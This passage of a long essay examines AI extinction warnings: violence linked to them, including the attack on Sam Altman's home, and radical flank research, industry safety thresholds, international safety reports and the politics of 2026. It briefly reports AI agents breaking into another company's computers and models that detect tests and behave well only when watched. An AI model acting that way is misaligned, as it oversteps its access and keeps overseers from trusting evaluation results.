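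Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama planned the attack for weeks and travelled to California to kill Altman. They say he was carrying a document that argued against AI and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that authorities also said he had written about AI's risk to humanity. If the document is his, it shows that he held strong views about AI companies, but not where he got them or whether any organisation encouraged him to act. The Associated Press (2026) reported that his public defender, Diamond Ward, described his earlier public advocacy as peaceful.

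Ward says her client was suffering from acute psychosis. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and has received more than one diagnosis, though prosecutors complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge who refused bail accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis qualified him to seek treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not pursuing this in July. He was then awaiting a preliminary hearing set for 19 August. Delusions often draw on what a patient has been reading and hearing, so his illness and his opinions could both have contributed.

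In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an alleged threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a small protest group that had blockaded the company's entrance. Stop AI said that the man, one of its founders, had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. It said it had expelled him and warned the police and AI companies because it feared he might get a weapon. These are the group's allegations, and no attack was reported. The case suggests that a group can help prevent violence by reporting one of its own members, even if doing so brings bad publicity.

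### Who shares the blame

After the attack on Altman's home, Andreessen argued on X that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" shared the blame. Yudkowsky and others who want to halt superintelligence development replied that they condemn violence and are asking for laws and an international treaty.

Andreessen's best evidence is an essay that Yudkowsky wrote for *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce it. He told critics that he was describing how states would enforce a treaty, much as they might stop a country from building nuclear weapons. State enforcement does differ from private violence, since anyone who supports a law accepts that police will use force against those who break it. But few treaties are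 worth a risk of nuclear war, and a reader who accepts that this one is may find it harder to rule out a smaller crime.

Stating a high probability of extinction does not by itself imply that anyone should commit violence. To get from one to the other, a person must also believe that the attack would make extinction less likely, that no lawful action would do as well and that no moral rule forbids it. If we ignore moral rules and count only lives,

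expected lives saved = 8 billion × (chance of survival with the attack − chance of survival without it).

People who think extinction is nearly certain should be especially careful not to reduce the small chance of survival that remains. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99% may find violence tempting because there seems to be almost nothing to lose. An attack could lower the chance of survival by at most one percentage point but could in principle raise it by 99. But if the remaining 1% depends on governments agreeing to a ban, and an attack makes agreement half as likely, the chance of survival falls to 0.5%, which means 40 million more expected deaths.

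Yudkowsky's own argument also implies that attacks on individuals would be useless. He thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone whichever company built it, so stopping one company would not prevent extinction if the others continued. Killing an executive would not stop even one company, because the board would appoint a replacement. He concludes that only a worldwide agreement could work, which is a strong practical reason against private violence, in addition to the moral one. A desperate or psychotic person may not follow the argument that far, so people who warn of extinction should state this conclusion as plainly as the danger.

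In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that people should be free to say in print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish them for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), ruling that the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A post that gives an executive's address and calls for an attack might meet that test, but a book that puts the chance of doom at 99% falls far short of it.

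Speakers can bear some moral responsibility for legal speech. Any warning that reaches 50 million people, including one about pandemics or climate change, will reach a few who are violent or seriously ill, so that alone cannot make the speaker guilty. It matters more whether the speaker presents particular people as murderers and tells the audience that lawful action is hopeless. Andreessen's manifesto comes close to the first, because it calls deaths that result from slowing AI down "a form of murder". The standard he applied to Yudkowsky would make Andreessen himself partly to blame if someone attacked a safety researcher.

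### Bombs in Mexico and sabotage of pipelines

The Mexican extremists who cited grey goo called themselves Individuals Tending toward the Wild. In August 2011 a parcel bomb from the group injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The group admired Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician whose bombing campaign against industrial society killed three people between 1978 and 1995.

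Grey goo seems to have been more a justification for the attacks than their cause. The group opposed civilisation and technology in general, and its later statements gave up even Kaczynski's hope of a revolution. It could have found another reason to attack a university. If Drexler's warning made him responsible for the bombs, nobody could safely publish a warning about any technology. But the attackers targeted nanotechnology researchers, so a frightening scenario may influence whom violent people attack even when it does not make them violent.

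Climate activists have mostly damaged property and almost always avoided hurting people, though someone who believes that billions of lives are at stake could easily reject that limit. In 2016 and 2017 Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya sabotaged the Dakota Access Pipeline during its construction in the American Midwest, but it began carrying oil in 2017. They confessed publicly, and in 2021 a judge sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison, a term made longer because the court treated the crime as terrorism. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm defended sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), arguing that decades of peaceful protest had failed to stop investment in fossil fuels, but he rejected violence against people.

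More than half of the young people in the ten-country survey agreed that humanity is doomed, yet hardly any climate activists have tried to kill an oil executive. This is evidence that predictions of doom don't regularly lead to killing. The comparison with AI is imperfect because thousands of companies and billions of consumers cause climate change, whereas a few famous people run the leading AI companies. An attacker can more easily imagine that killing one of them would matter.

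### When radicals help or harm moderates

Some activists think that radicals help a movement even when the public dislikes them, because they make the movement's other members look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether this other group had radical aims or used radical tactics, such as destroying property.

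Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, but not when it only had radical aims. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so participants identified with them more. They gave these opinions just after reading a short description, and the experiments did not measure whether the movement achieved its aims.

Markus Ostarek and three colleagues, including Simpson, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a protest group, disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which fits the theory. But the protests were national news, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison, and something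 else in the news that month could have contributed to such a small rise.

Radicals usually harm their own standing, and serious violence can harm a wider cause. In a 2018 experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, people who read that anti-racist protesters had attacked white nationalists supported the protesters less and the white nationalists more. Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, while non-violent protests earlier in the decade had helped the Democrats. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared 106 mass non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that an armed group alongside a campaign made no consistent difference to its success but tended to reduce participation.

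Moderates seem to benefit from radicals when the public can tell the two apart and the radicals disrupt life or damage property but do not attack people. Simpson and his colleagues made the groups easy to tell apart by describing them separately. Outside an experiment, opponents have an incentive to blur the difference, as Andreessen did when he blamed a single "apocalypse cult" for an attack that Yudkowsky condemned. The Altman attack also fails the second condition, because prosecutors describe it as attempted murder. None of these experiments tested how the public reacts to an attempt to kill a named person, but the studies of violent protest suggest that such an attempt would damage the cause.

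## Which sources of credibility AI safety has, and how it is received

Opponents can most easily lump moderates together with extremists when the moderates can offer only their own word. The table lists other ways that researchers in the older risk fields earned trust, what each one requires, and its closest equivalent in AI safety.

| Method | What it needs | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
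| Measurement | Past events to count, or existing hazards to survey | Tests of what models can do, and records of misbehaviour |
| Warning scale | An agreed way to calculate the danger | Capability thresholds that companies set for their own models |
| Rebuttal | Facts that outsiders can check for themselves | Anyone can test a released model, but nobody can test a future one |
| Standing panel | A body of research, and governments willing to accept findings they dislike | An international report that governments asked for but do not approve |
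| Review after a failed alarm | A clear outcome and a reviewer with no stake in it | Reviews mostly by the people who raised the alarm |
| Exclusion | Agreement on who belongs to the field | A split between researchers on present harms and researchers on extinction |

### Capabilities without an impact rate

Astronomers estimated the rate of impacts by counting craters and asteroids. Nobody can calculate a rate for catastrophic loss of control over AI, because it has never happened and no superintelligences exist to count. Researchers can, however, measure what present systems do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Investigators have also documented misbehaviour, including a case in which OpenAI's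 agents broke into another company's computers.

These measurements cover only part of the risk, which can be broken down as

chance of catastrophe = P(AI becomes capable enough) × P(its aims are harmful, given that) × P(people fail to stop it, given both).

Suppose good tests of capability put the first term at 90%. People who have read the same research might still put each of the other two anywhere from 5% to 80%. Multiplying the three terms then gives an answer between 0.2% and 58%, a more than 250-fold range, compared with about thirtyfold for the asteroid estimate. Better capability tests would hardly narrow that range.

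Behavioural tests provide evidence about the other two terms, but they are becoming harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An asteroid's orbit, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes a safety test 95% of the time while a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3%. But if a dangerous model recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, it passes 55% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 13%.

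### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Capability thresholds are the nearest thing AI has to the Torino Scale. A company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, tests each new model for it, and promises stronger safeguards if the model has it. Anthropic published the first set of thresholds in September 2023, borrowing the idea of numbered levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon produced their own. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* notes that the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remains uncertain.

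A Torino rating combines the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth with the damage it would do, whereas an AI capability threshold describes what a model can do but not how likely people are to be harmed. AI companies also write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results, while separate teams calculate an asteroid's odds from public data. The thresholds have still had some effect. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

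AI companies have changed what they promise, whereas astronomers changed only the wording of the Torino Scale and not the calculations behind it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked under its safety framework. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month Anthropic narrowed the security it had promised at its third safety level, shortly before it released a model at that level. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones set the pace.

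That argument may be correct, and some revision is sensible while people are still learning how to test these systems. The companies also publish each version, so critics can compare them. But a limit gives outsiders little assurance if a company can loosen it just as it begins to constrain the company. Thresholds shared by several developers would be more convincing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites one attempt, a risk management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, which reached its second version in July 2026.

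### A panel without government approval

The International AI Safety Report is a shared account of the science that world leaders asked for at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The British government commissioned the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. According to its Office of the Chair, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run its secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

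More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a consolidated draft, as did senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the text and recommended no policies.

In climate science, governments approve the summary line by line, so an oil exporter's agreement to a finding is evidence for it. Saudi Arabia nominated an expert to the AI report's panel, but its government did not have to approve any of the text. Governments therefore cannot weaken the AI report, but they can ignore it without contradicting anything they agreed to. China also nominated an expert, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, did not.

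The contributors held different views of the danger. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. A summary that both camps helped to write deserves more trust than one from either alone, though advisers could comment without endorsing the result.

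The two editions came out thirteen months apart, with shorter updates in between, compared with six or seven years for climate reports. Even that pace is slow for AI. Within months of the February edition, a model had passed the three-hour mark on programming tasks.

The United Nations has since created a second panel. According to Space Daily, it aims to do for AI what the climate panel does for global warming, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, introduced it with the words "Less hype, less fear." The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so governments don't approve its findings either. The panel published *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. Its main conclusion, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026), is that nobody can currently guarantee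 that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is a cautious claim, since hardly anyone could give such a guarantee for synthetic biology either. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, notes that he also co-chairs this panel, so agreement between the two bodies is not fully independent.

### GPT-2 and the missing inquest

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in a plausible style. The company released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, but newspapers reported that the company had built something too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

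Staged release resembles what Neustadt and Fineberg wished officials had done in 1976, which was to make a vaccine but wait before giving it to people. OpenAI could watch what people did with each version before releasing the next. It also published a review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), and invited outsiders to run tests. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and text from the next size down 6.72, so a propagandist had lost little while the full model was withheld.

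In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of OpenAI's full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Their release accidentally tested whether OpenAI's caution had prevented harm, and no wave of abuse followed. The fear was probably exaggerated for that model, though investigators can easily miss machine-written spam. But people later used better models for fraud and propaganda, so OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse several years early.

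Nobody independent investigated how OpenAI handled the release of GPT-2. Most of the people who wrote the review worked for the company or with it, and OpenAI never said in advance how much misuse would make it stop the release. As a result, people still cite GPT-2 both as proof that AI companies raise false alarms and as a model of responsible caution.

A later alarm did get an outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), though it could not demand Anthropic's records as an official inquiry might. The review supported the company only in part, because it found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

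### Present harms and extinction

Nanotechnologists who rejected grey goo turned to particles whose effects they could measure. Some AI researchers also study harms they can measure. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Companies could not dismiss this as speculation, and some improved their products.

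Many researchers who study the harms AI already causes distance themselves from predictions of extinction. This lets them avoid the association with science fiction and keep attention on the people being hurt. Some people in AI safety distance themselves from that research in turn, which keeps them out of political disputes over race and free speech. The British government made the same separation in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the second leaves these topics to others so it can concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

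Safety researchers also give up the field's best record of measuring a harm and getting it reduced, while researchers on present harms lose allies who want many of the same rules, such as independent testing and incident reporting.

The main argument for the split is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits, then said how much various dangers worried them. Whichever headlines they read, they worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about bias,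 misinformation or lost jobs, and Fabrizio Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich statement that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Emma Hoes dismissively mentioned "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. She had apparently not set out to help people who warn of extinction, which makes the finding a little more credible. But the experiments recorded opinions just after people had read some headlines. They did not measure effects on budgets or committee time, which are limited. The British institute and the international report both dropped bias when they took up extreme risks, so the charge that extreme risks distract from other harms may be truer of institutions than of the public.

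### Companies as allies and as the source of the danger

Astronomers had awkward allies in the weapons scientists, who offered to blow up asteroids. AI safety is in a harder position because AI companies build the systems they warn about, employ many of the researchers who study the danger, and control access to the newest models.

OpenAI showed how fragile that support can be. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Less than a year later, both leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, which also builds AI products, because few other employers can offer the models and computing power his research needs.

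Critics on the right see the warnings as a commercial strategy. A week after Anthropic sold shares to the public, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) claimed that the company had spent years amplifying fear to rig the industry's rules in its favour. Anthropic does gain if regulation burdens smaller rivals more. But a company that only wanted to sell shares would be unlikely to choose staff who tell the public that its product might kill them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes him as saying the chance is above 10% within the next decade.

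Acting against one's own interests is better evidence of sincerity than making statements. About 1,337 people at the major Western AI companies have asked the American government to help pace AI progress, according to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses some steps that Anthropic has also taken alone. In the largest, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, but a small measure next to the danger Amodei describes.

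The employees' sincerity removes only one reason to discount what they say, and it doesn't show that they are right. They read the same internal research and talk to one another, so their 1,337 signatures represent far fewer independent opinions.

### The public

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it gave no probability, date or remedy. It mainly showed journalists and officials that respectable people held the view. The Bletchley summit followed within six months.

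The public has become warier of AI, though for many reasons. NBC News found in March 2026 that 57% of registered American voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* mentions British polls with support for regulation "as high as 89%", but that is the highest figure available, and such results depend heavily on the question. A voter who wants rules may be thinking of job losses, fake videos or a nearby data centre.

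*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by the AI campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), argues that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. It reports tests of messages on 1,063 people and recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This may well win more support, but a campaigner who fears extinction and talks about jobs could arouse the same suspicion as the Foresight Institute did when it began to stress beneficial uses of nanotechnology.

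### Officials in 2026

Ministers used to avoid discussing loss of control of AI, but several now do so openly. When an opposition leader raised Hubinger's warning in Parliament in September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it might also provide solutions. By 30 November he was speaking of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Under it, people would be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and AI would serve the public good.

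Burnham had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its directors as writing that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently do what its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, and they found "significant limitations" in those techniques (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

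Chinese officials have used similar language. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. This warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing uses these dangers to argue for international cooperation and against export controls, a position that serves China's interests whether or not models are escaping human constraint.

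Members of the US Congress have gone from holding hearings to proposing bills. In June the newsletter Transformer covered a proposal by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, by December there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Each would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

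President Trump has rejected concern about AI entirely. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called on companies to slow down, he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called the fear of AI wilder than the "Global Warming Scam" and denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology. His adviser David Sacks, a technology investor, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", timed for the election. When the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for reform, Sacks suggested that this too was "orchestrated", *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports.

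These claims have the structure Barkun found in conspiracy theories, and they are hard to refute. If Coxon had stayed, for example, Sacks could have said that even Anthropic's staff did not believe the warnings.

Trump's government has been less dismissive in practice. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of advanced models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese governments held in the same month as the "Hoax Buster" posts. But *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global regulation while President Xi Jinping asked for cooperation on safety.

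### Attention and truth

Whether officials take a warning seriously doesn't show whether it is right. In 1976, President Ford tried to vaccinate the whole United States against a swine flu virus that had already disappeared, while people joked about astronomers who warned of asteroid impacts, even though their crater counts were sound. A prime minister's speech is therefore evidence about AI only to the extent that he knows something the public doesn't.

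Burnham's institute tests advanced models itself, and its staff do not depend on sales. But he also relied on conversations with Amodei and with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the institute's letter drew on the companies' own figures for how much of their research AI now does. Someone who hears the same warning from Anthropic, the institute, Burnham and a newspaper has therefore heard fewer than four independent opinions. The institute's claim is also narrower than many headlines suggested. It said that nobody knows how to guarantee safety, which does not mean that disaster is likely.

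Sceptics who address the argument itself deserve more attention than those who call it a hoax. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines each step from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. It overstates the claim made in *AI 2027* by describing it as near-certain ruin, since people keep control in one of that scenario's two endings. But it is right that the conclusion depends on every step holding, and a prime minister's alarm or a president's scorn doesn't help to establish whether they do.
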